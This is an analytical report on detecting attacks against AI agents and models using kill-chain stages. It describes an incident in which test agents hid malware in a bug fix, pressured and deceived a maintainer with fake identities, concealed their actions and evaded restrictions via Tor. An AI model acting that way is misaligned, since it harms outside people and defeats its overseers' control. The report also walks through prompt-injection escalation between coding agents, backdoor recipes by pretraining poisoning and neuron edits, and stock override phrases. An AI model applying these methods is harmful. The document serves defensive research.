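The detector works well on new versions of the worm if the company accepts a few misses. It does worse on a different mailbox, Clinton's emails, where it flagged about one harmless draft in eight. At that rate, users would soon learn to ignore it.

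The last column may make detection look worse than it is. Cohen and colleagues labelled a draft as a worm whenever the malicious email was among the model's inputs, even if the model hadn't copied it. Some of the hardest "worms" to detect could therefore be drafts that would not have infected anyone.

Half the drafts in these tests came from the worm. If only one in 10,000 did, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would mean about 150 false alerts for each true one. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector. Because the three measures mostly compare wording, such an attacker might ask the model to reword the malicious text each time instead of copying it.

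The stored email is harder to pick out. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* compared the worm's text with Clinton's emails and found it close in meaning to some of them. A defender searching the store for messages unlike the rest could easily miss it.

### One coding agent changing another's settings

In September 2025, Rehberger described a way to move between two agents on one computer. Developers often use several coding agents on the same project, and each agent reads its settings from files that the others can change. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* demonstrates the attack with GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code:

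1. Copilot reads a prompt injection while working on the project.
2. The injection makes Copilot add a malicious MCP server to Claude Code's configuration file.
3. When the developer next uses Claude Code, it loads the new setting and runs the attacker's code.
4. Claude Code can then change Copilot's settings in return.

The attack combines lateral movement with persistence. The new setting stays in the file until somebody removes it, and it takes effect without any search. The attack also gets around an earlier fix. After Rehberger showed that agents could rewrite their own settings, developers of coding agents began to prevent this, but Willison (2025) points out that the restriction doesn't help if a second agent can edit the settings.

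Embrace The Red reports that Microsoft did not consider the demonstration severe enough for an immediate fix. Kaplan independently tried the same technique in March 2026 and found that it still worked (*Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, 2026).

The write to the configuration file is a good place for a detection rule because a coding agent rarely needs to add an MCP server to a different agent's settings, although developers do change these files. Rehberger recommends that agents ask for approval before writing to any file or folder whose name begins with a dot, as many programs' settings do. For malicious settings that arrive with a downloaded project, the security company Adversa AI advises defenders to inspect the commands in the settings files and monitor the programs that an agent starts. Monitoring could still catch the attack if the inspection failed.

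Narayan and colleagues use Rehberger's case as one of their scenarios for ChainWatch. One ChainWatch rule would block a change to an MCP configuration late in an attack. But if Copilot edited the file with its built-in tools, the change wouldn't pass through ChainWatch, so the defender would need a record of file changes on the computer. Neither Narayan and colleagues nor Embrace The Red reports detection rates.

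Agents can also spread instructions through the accounts that users connect to them. *ChatGPT's memory feature supercharges prompt injection* (Nelson) describes ZombieAgent, a demonstration by the security company Radware. It used ChatGPT's memory to make an injection persist and ChatGPT's connections to other services to spread it. A rule for configuration files would not detect this attack, but a record of memory writes might.

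### The harmful action

In the last stage, the attacker achieves a goal, such as stolen data, a payment, an open window or control of a computer. Schneier and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run code on the computer may start a second, conventional attack from there. Ordinary detection rules for stolen passwords and unfamiliar programs then become useful again.

For data theft, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together put an agent at risk:

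- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data.

The invoice agent meets all three conditions, since it reads the contract, opens the supplier's invoice and sends email. A company can check for these conditions before any attack happens, and removing any one of them blocks this route to theft. For example, if the agent couldn't contact anyone outside the company, it couldn't send the contract to the supplier. The third condition is easy to overlook because an agent can meet it without an email tool. EchoLeak used an image in an answer, and ZombAI used requests to a storage service.

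The conditions apply only to data theft. The attacker who used Gemini to open a window needed neither private data nor a way to send it out. An agent that reads invoices and makes payments could lose money without them too. For these agents, the company has to list the harmful actions that each agent's tools allow.

Many useful agents need all three of Willison's conditions, so the company has to check the agents' actions. An attacker can reword an injection endlessly, but most attacks can't do harm without a tool call that names a specific recipient, amount or web address. The software can hold that call until it has been checked. Schneier and colleagues describe two such checks. One compares the call with the user's request, which NVIDIA also advises, and the other applies fixed rules, such as a list of approved recipients. Narayan and colleagues would block a call that sends out data the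 agent has just read.

If an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice that contains a fraudster's account number, the payment matches the request, so the software would have to compare the number with a trusted record of the supplier's account to catch the fraud. A check on tool calls alone would also have missed EchoLeak, so the model's answers need checking too.

A canary token is fake data that a defender plants among real data to reveal a theft. For example, a company could add a contract with an invented supplier to its document store and give it a unique reference number. Nobody has a reason to send that number out, so if it appears in an outgoing email or web address, data has leaked. This check doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the injection. Schneier and colleagues rate canary tokens as easy to deploy and maintain, with no effect on the agent's normal work.

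A rule that alerts on every retrieval of the fake contract would produce false positives, because an agent may retrieve it during a legitimate search. A rule that looks for the token in outgoing data should be much more precise, but it alerts late and prevents the theft only if the software checks the message before sending it.

Canary tokens should work best against attackers who take whatever they can find. Morris II is designed to extract up to 20 pieces of confidential information, so a fake phone number marked "private" in a mailbox would have a fair chance of ending up in the draft. Reprompt targeted the user's location and last conversation, so it would not have touched a fake document. A canary token might also miss the dishonest supplier, who wants one particular contract. An attacker can also evade a search for the exact reference number by having the model encode or paraphrase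 the data. Schneier and colleagues report no recall or precision for canary tokens or for either kind of tool-call check.

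## Attacks on training data, model files and model access

The attacks described so far put instructions into the model's context window. Attackers can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it, copy it, or give it inputs that it misreads. ATLAS covers all of these attacks. The four stage models barely cover them, although NVIDIA's includes a poison stage for training data.

| Attack | ATLAS tactics | Where a defender could see it |
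|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Resource Development, Initial Access, Persistence | Records of where the data came from, tests of the finished model |
| Backdoor in the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) | AI Attack Staging, Initial Access, Persistence | The weights themselves, the agent's actions |
| Tampered model file | AI Attack Staging, Initial Access, Persistence, Execution | File signatures, malware scans, programs that start when the model loads |
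| Copying a model through queries | AI Model Access, Exfiltration, Impact | The provider's query logs |
| Inputs altered to cause misclassification | AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging, then Initial Access, Defense Evasion or Impact | Trial queries, later effects of the mistake |

MITRE directly links most of these techniques to their tactics. The Initial Access, Execution and Defense Evasion labels, and the Impact label in the last row, follow instead from MITRE's descriptions.

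### A backdoor from web page to trigger

A backdoor in a model is hidden behaviour, rather than a separate program, and appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be harmless text, so a detector that looks for injected instructions will not catch it.

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of web text (pretraining). They then train it on a smaller, usually private set of examples that teach it to follow instructions and use tools (post-training). Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether someone who can only publish text on the web could plant a backdoor that survives post-training. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text. Their most successful attack works like this:

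1. The attacker publishes ordinary-looking technical documents, such as forum answers and notes on software changes. Each one states as a fact that file paths containing "anthropic" call for a certain command, which downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.
2. A developer pretrains a model on web text that includes these documents. The backdoor barely shows yet, because the model hasn't learned the format in which agents issue commands.
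3. The developer post-trains the model on clean data. This teaches it the format, and the backdoor emerges.
4. A company deploys the model as an agent that works at the command line.
5. A user mentions a file path containing "anthropic", and the agent issues the attacker's command.

The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the triggered requests. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so on 13.1%. The poisoned models matched clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a capability test would not reveal the poisoning. A different trigger, a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it, worked on only 10.5% of requests with the largest model. In a single run with about 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, it still worked on 1.4%.

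Hu and colleagues carried out every step themselves. In practice, the records would be spread over several organisations:

| Event | ATLAS tactic | Who has a record | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker publishes the documents | Resource Development | The websites | Ordinary technical text |
| The documents enter a dataset | Initial Access | Whoever compiled the dataset | Web addresses and dates |
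| The model learns the backdoor | Persistence | The developer | Normal test scores |
| The trigger appears | – | The company using the agent | An ordinary file path |
| The agent runs the command | Execution | The company using the agent | A script downloaded and run at once |

Months could pass between the first event and the last, and no log connects them. An analyst who found the command on a company computer couldn't trace it to a forum answer. Whoever compiled the dataset might discover the poisoned documents later but wouldn't know which companies were using models trained on them. The attacker does nothing visible in the meantime and can rewrite the script at any time without touching the model.

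Hu and colleagues consider monitoring the agent's actions more practical than filtering the data, because a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document. The agent has to issue the command no matter what triggers it. A rule that flags scripts an agent downloads and immediately runs would catch this attack, but some legitimate software installs the same way, so the rule would need a list of approved sources.

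### Poisoned data that looks harmless on its own

A company could screen a batch of training data by training a small model on it and checking how that model behaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a batch can pass this test and still create a backdoor once the developer mixes it with clean data.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

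Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data removes an ambiguity. In the poisoned batch, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can associate German with the task. The clean lists show the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The effect also appeared in other settings:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data without the clean data | With clean data |
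|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers like someone from the 19th century, after training on old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads other digits as a 7, after training on mislabelled images | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third result is the most relevant to safety but also the weakest, because the model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The experiments used small models and involved only fine-tuning, except for the one on the image classifier. They don't show how often this would happen during the training of a large commercial model.

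Even so, they suggest that a defender can't determine whether data is safe just by screening it on arrival. A batch that passes screening in March could become harmful in June because somebody adds clean data. Developers therefore need to test the model trained on the full mixture and record which batches went into it, so that they can repeat the test when the mixture changes. The test may still miss the backdoor if none of the prompts mention Michael. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers, so standardising names and templates before combining data from different sources might help, though Clarke and colleagues haven't tested this as a defence.

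### Tampered model files

Many companies download a finished model from a public repository instead of training one. Some model files can run code when a program loads them. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the repository Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others using the same weakness were still appearing a year later.

This attack fits Lockheed Martin's stages well. The attacker hides code in a file, the victim downloads it, and loading it runs the code. Conventional defences also apply. Microsoft, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence. Smith and Ingram advise loading new models in an isolated environment first, where a defender can see whether the models start other programs or contact outside servers.

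A model file can also be malicious without containing malware, so a malware scanner may find nothing wrong with it. Some file formats package the weights with the template that assembles the model's prompt, and an attacker who changes this template can add a hidden instruction to every conversation. MITRE added this technique in July 2026.

A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would reveal the change if the company compared it with the publisher's original. A digital signature also identifies the publisher. Neither helps if the publisher is the attacker, or if the model learned a backdoor before the publisher signed it. Many users download compressed versions made by third parties, whose checksums legitimately differ from the original's. Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression itself activates hidden behaviour, so a company should test the version it will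 run.

### Microsoft's seven-neuron backdoor

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, created backdoors by changing only six or seven neurons in a finished model. A neuron is a small unit that, when active, makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. The researchers, all at Microsoft, call the method Lazarus because it uses dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on the model's normal output. The coding agent Claude Code discovered the core idea in February 2026. The method has four steps:

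1. Collect examples of the agent's normal work, and put the attacker's command after the trigger in some of them.
2. Find dormant neurons in the last layer of the relevant type, one for each token of the command.
3. Set each neuron to become active only after the trigger and the earlier tokens of the command, and to push the model towards the next token.
4. If necessary, adjust those neurons with a few hundred short training steps to reduce side effects.

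Seven neurons can produce only a short command, but that command can download and run a longer script. The attacker needs write access to the weights, either as an insider or by publishing an altered copy of a public model.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three models, using a harmless command. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they used 23 examples to change seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the layer. The model then predicted the command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of those without it. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to alter, with a rate of 51% using 23 examples and 83.7% using 2,393. On a test of command-line work, the altered Qwen models completed 37 of 88 tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that a buyer would be unlikely to notice.

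These rates mostly measure predictions in recorded sessions, so they don't show how often a freely running agent would carry out the command. The attacker also has to match the format that the victim's agent uses for commands. One edit of Qwen, intended to work with several agents, succeeded 26% and 75% of the time with two agents whose formats were in the training examples, and 40% of the time with a third whose format wasn't.

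The researchers collected 114 altered models and 103 clean ones to test detection. They gave each model to two AI systems, which could inspect the weights and run the model but had no original to compare it with. They also built a statistical detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights, such as neurons that push strongly towards a single token.

| Detector | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged | No decision |
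|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 27.2% of altered, 99.0% of clean |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.6% of altered, 4.9% of clean |
| Statistical detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | – |

Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), presents the threat as detectable by advanced AI agents, though the results are more mixed. Astra never classified an altered model as clean, but it didn't classify any of the unaltered models as clean either. Opus classified 47 altered models as clean.

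The statistical detector's figures come from a test set of only 35 altered and 31 clean models. The altered models in its training and test sets were all made from the same three originals with the same method, so it might miss other kinds of edits. Its false-positive rate is also too high for scanning a whole repository. If 10 of 10,000 models had a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of them along with 967 clean models. It is better suited to a company choosing one model for closer inspection.

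A company with a trusted original can do better by comparing the two versions, as Zeng and colleagues also recommend. The Lazarus edit should stand out because it changes a few weights by a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly.

Microsoft had already released a different scanner in February 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), it looks for unusual attention to the trigger, memorised examples of the poisoned data, and reactions to approximate versions of the trigger. Looking for memorised examples suits backdoors that a model learns from data, but would probably be less useful against Lazarus, which changes only a few neurons.

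### Copying a model and misleading it

An attacker can copy a model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. The attacker may be a paying customer, and nothing malicious enters the system. But the whole attack appears in the provider's own logs, which isn't true of data poisoning.

The software company Red Hat lists high query volume, systematic coverage of a subject and repeated templates as signs that someone is copying a model. A customer who uses the model to write thousands of product descriptions would show some of the same signs. MITRE warns that attackers can go through services that resell access, which spread the queries over many accounts and cloud platforms. A limit on each account would then miss the attack, so the provider would have to look for similar queries across accounts. An alert partway through the attack is still useful, because stopping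 the queries leaves the attacker with less data to train on.

A copy can also help with a misclassification attack on the original, in which the attacker alters an input, often in a way that people hardly notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Smith and Ingram show a photograph of a school bus that a model labels an ostrich after such a change. Attackers can find a change that works by sending many slightly different images to the target, but these queries may show up in its logs. If they work on a copy instead, the target may receive only the final image.

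That final image is hard to detect because the model's mistake looks like a normal answer. If the target is a malware detector, a successful attack produces no alert, so the defender has to rely on other evidence, such as what the program does once it runs. Smith and Ingram also caution that misclassification attacks from academic research may fail under real conditions, and that an intruder who already has access to the system often has easier ways to manipulate it.

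### Whether stages improve on a checklist

A checklist already covers most of these defences. Red Hat recommends tracking where data comes from, keeping fixed versions of datasets, verifying downloaded models, testing for triggers, and limiting and monitoring queries. Dividing the attack into stages adds little for tampered files and model copying, because however it is divided, a company should check a file before loading it and a provider should look for suspicious patterns in its queries.

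Kill-chain stages are more useful for backdoors that make an agent act. Red Hat's recommended steps against poisoning and backdoors all concern the data and the model, although elsewhere it advises monitoring for compromised outputs. Tracing the attack to its last stage adds the agent's commands to what defenders can monitor. For a company that uses somebody else's model, those commands may be the only clear evidence of a backdoor, and a rule that detects them works whether the backdoor was planted through a web page or by editing seven neurons.

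The stages can also give that company false confidence, because most of them happen on systems it can't monitor. It can ask the developer for data records and test results, but it can't search the developer's logs. A checklist naming the organisation responsible for each check would show more clearly than a list of ATLAS tactics which checks the company can't do itself.

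## Whether the argument for stage-by-stage detection holds for AI systems

A company that uses somebody else's model may see only the end of an attack. According to Hutchins and colleagues, that can be enough, because an intruder who fails at one stage fails altogether. The argument for stage-by-stage detection rests on four premises:

1. An attack has to pass through the stages.
2. Each stage leaves a trace that the defender can record.
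3. There is time between stages to act.
4. Attackers repeat themselves, so a rule written for one attack catches the next.

All four premises held in Lockheed Martin's 2009 case, where the team had almost three weeks to study the first email before the next attempt. They hold less well for attacks on AI systems.

### How many stages the documented attacks include

The promptware paper offers the most direct evidence on whether attacks have to pass through the stages. Schneier and colleagues recorded which of their seven stages were present in each of 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They call these cases "prominent" but give no rules for choosing them. They don't say how they decided whether a stage was present, or whether a second person checked those decisions.

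| Stages in the attack | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Three | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Four | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Five | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Six or seven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All attacks | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

By this count, 22 attacks had four or more stages, which matches the total from the entries for the individual attacks. Elsewhere in the paper, Schneier and colleagues write "at least" 21 and "at least" 15. Neither is strictly wrong, and 15 is the correct figure for the last period alone, but readers who quote the paper can easily cite different numbers.

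Schneier and colleagues conclude that attacks have become longer over time. The average rose from 2.7 stages in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in the last period, so most of the growth came early, and the 2023 average is based on only three attacks. The choice of incidents could also explain some of the increase. A worm attracts more attention than a simple injection, so longer attacks may be more likely to be included in a list of prominent ones.

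Counting the same entries by stage gives a clearer answer:

| Stage | Attacks that include it (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Initial access | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 |
| Persistence | 17 |
| Command and control (C2) | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 36 |

Initial access and actions on objective appear in every attack, since few people would publish an attack that never got in or had no effect. Privilege escalation is common partly because Schneier and colleagues apply the label broadly. Each of the other four stages appears in fewer than half of the attacks. A company that watched only for persistence could not have caught 19 of the 36. Only ZombAI and Reprompt used prompts for C2.

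Schneier and colleagues accept that attackers skip stages, and they offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". But each skipped stage removes a chance to catch the attacker, which weakens the case for spreading detection across the whole chain.

Suppose a defender has one rule for each stage, each rule catches half of the attacks that reach it, and the rules fail independently. A seven-stage attack would escape every rule less than 1% of the time, but a two-stage attack would escape 25% of the time. For the mix of attacks in the promptware paper, the average escape rate is about 9%. The real figure would probably be higher, because rules that rely on the same log or classifier tend to fail together.

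A weaker version of the premise holds. A prompt-based attack has to get text into the model's context window and produce a harmful output or action. A defender who reliably blocks either step stops the attack, whatever steps come between them.

### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

Judging by the sources that Schneier and colleagues cite, 34 of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers or security companies, and Rehberger alone accounts for 12. The other two are a newspaper's test of ChatGPT's search tool and a contest to persuade an AI agent called Freysa to hand over its prize money. Someone won about $47,000 on the 482nd attempt. The 36 cases therefore show which stages are possible but are weak evidence of which ones criminals use.

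Two searches of the public web produced very different results. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search for injections in 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Another 3,312 came from two search engines for internet-connected servers. The table shows the apparent aims of the injections, some of which have more than one.

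| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from using personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

About 78% of the injections came from the websites' own operators, many of whom wanted to keep AI systems away from their content. The most common type is a command to the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Such an injection would count as two or three stages in the promptware model.

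These injections rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models were asked to summarise a page containing an injection. The models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to influence AI search results and attempts to deter AI agents, but only a few crude injections aimed at stealing data. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. However, the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

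Both searches started from known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and covered public web pages, so they would miss instructions sent in an email or shared document. An attacker targeting a particular company would more likely use one of those, and might word the instructions like an ordinary request, as in EchoLeak.

Some attackers do choose specific targets. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found programs on its network containing hidden instructions meant to manipulate its detection systems. Using a language model to detect attacks gives attackers another model to target with prompt injection.

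The published demonstrations probably overrepresent long attacks, and the web searches short and clumsy ones. No source gives the typical number of stages in a serious criminal attack, so a defender shouldn't assume that one will include persistence or C2.

### What agents and MCP record by default

The software around an agent handles every prompt, tool call and result, so it could record all of them. In principle, a defender could have a more complete record of an attack on an agent than of an ordinary intrusion, where much of the activity happens inside the attacker's own programs.

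But the software doesn't necessarily keep these records. Narayan and colleagues point out that the MCP specification doesn't require anyone to log tool calls. It also provides no built-in way for the agent's side to detect that a server has changed a tool's definition after the user approved it. If a product did only what the specification requires, an analyst might be unable to find out which calls the agent made or what the tool descriptions were at the time.

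Both gaps matter for the WhatsApp attack. If the tool's owner restored the harmless description afterwards, the company might never find the malicious version. The attacker owns the server and controls any log it keeps, so the company needs to record the calls and descriptions on its own side.

A product can log more than the standard requires. Before relying on a detection rule, a company has to check what each of its agents records, how long the records last, and whether its own analysts can read them. The ShadowLeak demonstration showed that records on the provider's servers may not help.

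The log also has to contain what the model read, which may differ from what a person sees on the same page. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, about 70% of the injections were in parts of the server's response that a browser doesn't display. More than half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. A log that saved only the visible text would miss these.

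A detection rule can also raise a false alert. Many agents may remove the headers before passing a page to the model, in which case an injection in a header cannot affect the model. A rule that scanned the original response would still raise an alert. To judge such an alert, the analyst needs the exact text that entered the context window.

Companies and developers can fix missing logs more easily than the lack of a distinctive trace when the model accepts the attacker's instructions. The argument for stage-by-stage detection is therefore strongest for stages that involve a recorded action, such as writing to memory or calling a tool, and weakest for the takeover itself.

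### How much time a defender has

Few sources measure how long attacks on AI systems take. EchoLeak needed only one answer, and according to Narayan and colleagues, the documented multi-step attacks on agents span four to seven tool calls. If each call took ten seconds, a seven-call attack would take just over a minute, which is too short for an analyst to read an alert, understand it and stop the agent.

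Warnings may come just before the harm. In the bank-fraud scenario for ChainWatch, the first warning would come at the third call, when the agent adds the attacker's account as a payee, one call before it transfers the money.

Earlier in the attack, a malicious email or document can sit in a store for a long time, but the delay helps the defender only if a scan of the store detects the injection.

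Stage-by-stage defence is still possible against an attack that takes seconds, because the software around the agent can hold a tool call until it has been checked. ChainWatch's design, for example, blocks the transfer in the bank-fraud scenario but sends less serious warnings to a person. However, the decision to stop the attack has to be made before the call runs, usually without an analyst.

Some attacks are much slower, especially those that depend on people outside the system. In July 2026, an agent in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent spent 34 hours on this, according to the security company Red Sky Alliance. It needed a human to accept the code, so it had to wait for replies.

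AISI's *Incident Report* dates the agents' unsanctioned activity to July 25–28. The alert came on the morning of July 28, and AISI stopped every test run within an hour. A one-hour response is fast enough for a 34-hour attempt but too slow for one that takes seven quick tool calls. Even in the 34-hour attempt, most of the available time had passed before anyone knew about the problem.

Defenders may also have less time to detect attacks on ordinary networks. In its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns that attackers who use AI agents can now break into systems faster and on a larger scale.

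### Whether a rule for one attack catches the next

Prompt injections on the web appear to be very repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates, each a set of prompts that share most of their important words. The 54 most common templates cover 95% of the injections, and the top one appears 3,504 times. A short list of phrases would therefore seem to catch nearly all of them.

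One reason to doubt this is that Khodayari and colleagues found the injections by searching for 3,963 phrases built from known attacks. An injection with new wording would not be in their data, so the 95% applies only to injections that a phrase search can find.

Much of the repetition also comes from single websites. Of the ten templates that appear on the most pages, four are on only one host each, and only two are on more than 100 hosts. A site operator who puts the same instruction on 500 pages is counted many times, but this is little evidence of whether different attackers copy each other. Most of these operators have no reason to avoid detection.

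The 144 templates that appear only once make up 40% of the templates but less than 1% of the injections. A targeted attack would more likely resemble one of these than the request for random numbers.

Phrase searches also produce many false positives on web pages. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 43% of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl as injections. The rest were in harmless text, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem and used its Gemini model, and then human reviewers, to sort the matches.

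An attacker who knows about a phrase rule can avoid it with almost no effort. Writing a new exploit for Adobe Acrobat takes skill and time, whereas anyone can ask a language model for a hundred versions of the same instruction. Attackers can also revise malicious code quickly. In the AISI incident, the agent went through three versions of its malware while trying to get it accepted.

Proponents usually reply that an attacker can't change everything at once. In 2009, the intruders who targeted Lockheed Martin used a new exploit but kept their old server. Similarly, a prompt injection that steals data must send it somewhere, and a detection rule can check for that destination however the attacker words the prompt.

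Attackers can also acquire a destination for stolen data cheaply. One of the 36 cases in the promptware paper is ForcedLeak, an attack on the business software Salesforce Agentforce. The researchers behind the attack found a web domain whose registration had expired but which the product still trusted, and they bought it for $5. A rule that checked destinations against the list of approved domains would have let the stolen data through.

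Rules about behaviour, such as the one for emailed contracts, should last longer. CISA makes a similar point about AI-assisted attacks on ordinary networks, where attackers still use the same techniques as before. Attacks on AI systems may not stay as stable, because the agents' tools are still changing.

Lists of phrases and addresses can still catch careless attackers, and they cost little to run. A company that relies on them to catch targeted attacks assumes that the attackers reuse wording or infrastructure, which nobody has yet shown for serious attacks on AI systems.

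### The AISI incident, which had no attacker

An agent can cause harm even when nobody has injected a prompt, planted a backdoor or asked it to hurt anyone. In AISI's July 2026 test, which it ran 122 times with seven models, agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off.

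In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Red Sky Alliance, the most serious case began when an agent came across a real software project whose name shared a word with the fictional scenario. The agent offered the project a working bug fix with malware hidden in it, and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

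A student at the University of Texas at Dallas noticed the malware and warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent then tried to hide what it had done and used another fake account to discredit the student. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the setup led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. But it also behaved this way in some runs with the right instructions. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures, in which a model doesn't reliably act as intended, contributed to the incident.

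The table compares the agents' behaviour with the activities in the stage models. The possible traces are inferences from AISI's account.

| Activity | What the agents did | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Getting malicious content into the system | Nothing at first, but later agents found instructions that an earlier one had left on GitHub | The pages that the later agents read |
| Getting the model to follow it | Nothing at first, but later agents used what they found | The later agents' next actions |
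| Studying the target | Researched the project's maintainers | Web requests unrelated to the simulated network |
| Making access last | Left accounts and files for other agents to use | New accounts on GitHub |
| Sending new orders | No outside attacker did this | – |
| Spreading to other systems | Sent people files and messages to get them, or their coding tools, to run malicious code | Uploads to a file-transfer service |
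| Reaching the goal | Submitted the malicious code and argued for its approval | The submission itself |

The first agent's run had no malicious entry and no takeover, so a detector that scanned its input for injections would have found nothing. The later activities still left traces. A rule that flagged new accounts or code submitted to outside projects would work whether the agent was following an attacker's instructions or had chosen the action itself.

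The agent used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI's general security monitoring detected the data leaving through Tor, which exposed the incident. AISI had no system monitoring the agents' actions during the test, and is now adding one that can flag or block those actions in real time.

The incident also supports part of the premise about repetition. The later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had created, so a rule for those accounts could have caught the later agents too.

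In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten voluntary practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. All five describe the defender's work, so they don't replace a kill chain.

Several of the practices nevertheless deal with the later stages of an attack. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to find and restrict the ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission, to limit contact between agents, and to send necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They also recommend a list of approved destinations where possible. In AISI's test, such a list could have let the agents download tools without letting them contact strangers.

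The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that break the operator's rules or controls. An action counts as instructed if an attacker caused it through a prompt injection or a backdoor, so the guidance does not treat those attacks as the primary cause of a control incident. This definition separates rogue agents from hijacked ones, but an analyst who sees an agent submit malicious code may not know which kind it is.

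The analyst's next step depends on whether the agent was responding to an injection or acting on its own. After an injection, the team has to find the malicious text and remove it from any store or memory. If the agent acted on its own, there may be no such text, and the team has to change the task, the agent's permissions or the model. AISI's later agents are hard to classify because the instructions they used came from another agent, not a human attacker.

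Victims face a more familiar problem, and Lockheed Martin's original stages fit the software project's experience well. The agent researched its targets, hid malware in a bug fix and delivered it, and the maintainer stopped the attack by refusing the code. Parnes (2026) argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does advise organisations to accept reports from outsiders and to coordinate with affected parties, but the project had no access to AISI's logs while the agent was active.

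## How to rank stages for detection

Few companies have the resources to build a good detection rule for every stage of an attack, and each extra rule gives analysts more alerts to read. Companies therefore have to decide which rules to build first. A kill chain shows the order of the stages, but the most useful stage to watch isn't necessarily the first or the last.

### What makes a detection rule worth having

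Detection priority is the rank a company gives to detecting one stage or technique before others when money and attention are limited. It depends on five things:

- Reach: the share of attacks that pass through the stage. In the promptware paper, for example, persistence has a reach of 17 out of 36.
- Recall: the share of the attacks passing through the stage that raise an alert.
- Precision: the share of alerts that are attacks.
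- Harm averted: the damage that the company can still prevent when the alert arrives.
- Cost per alert: the analyst's time, plus any disruption to the user.

The following formula combines them. It is an illustration, not an established method.

Value of a rule = (attacks caught × harm averted per attack) − (alerts × cost per alert)

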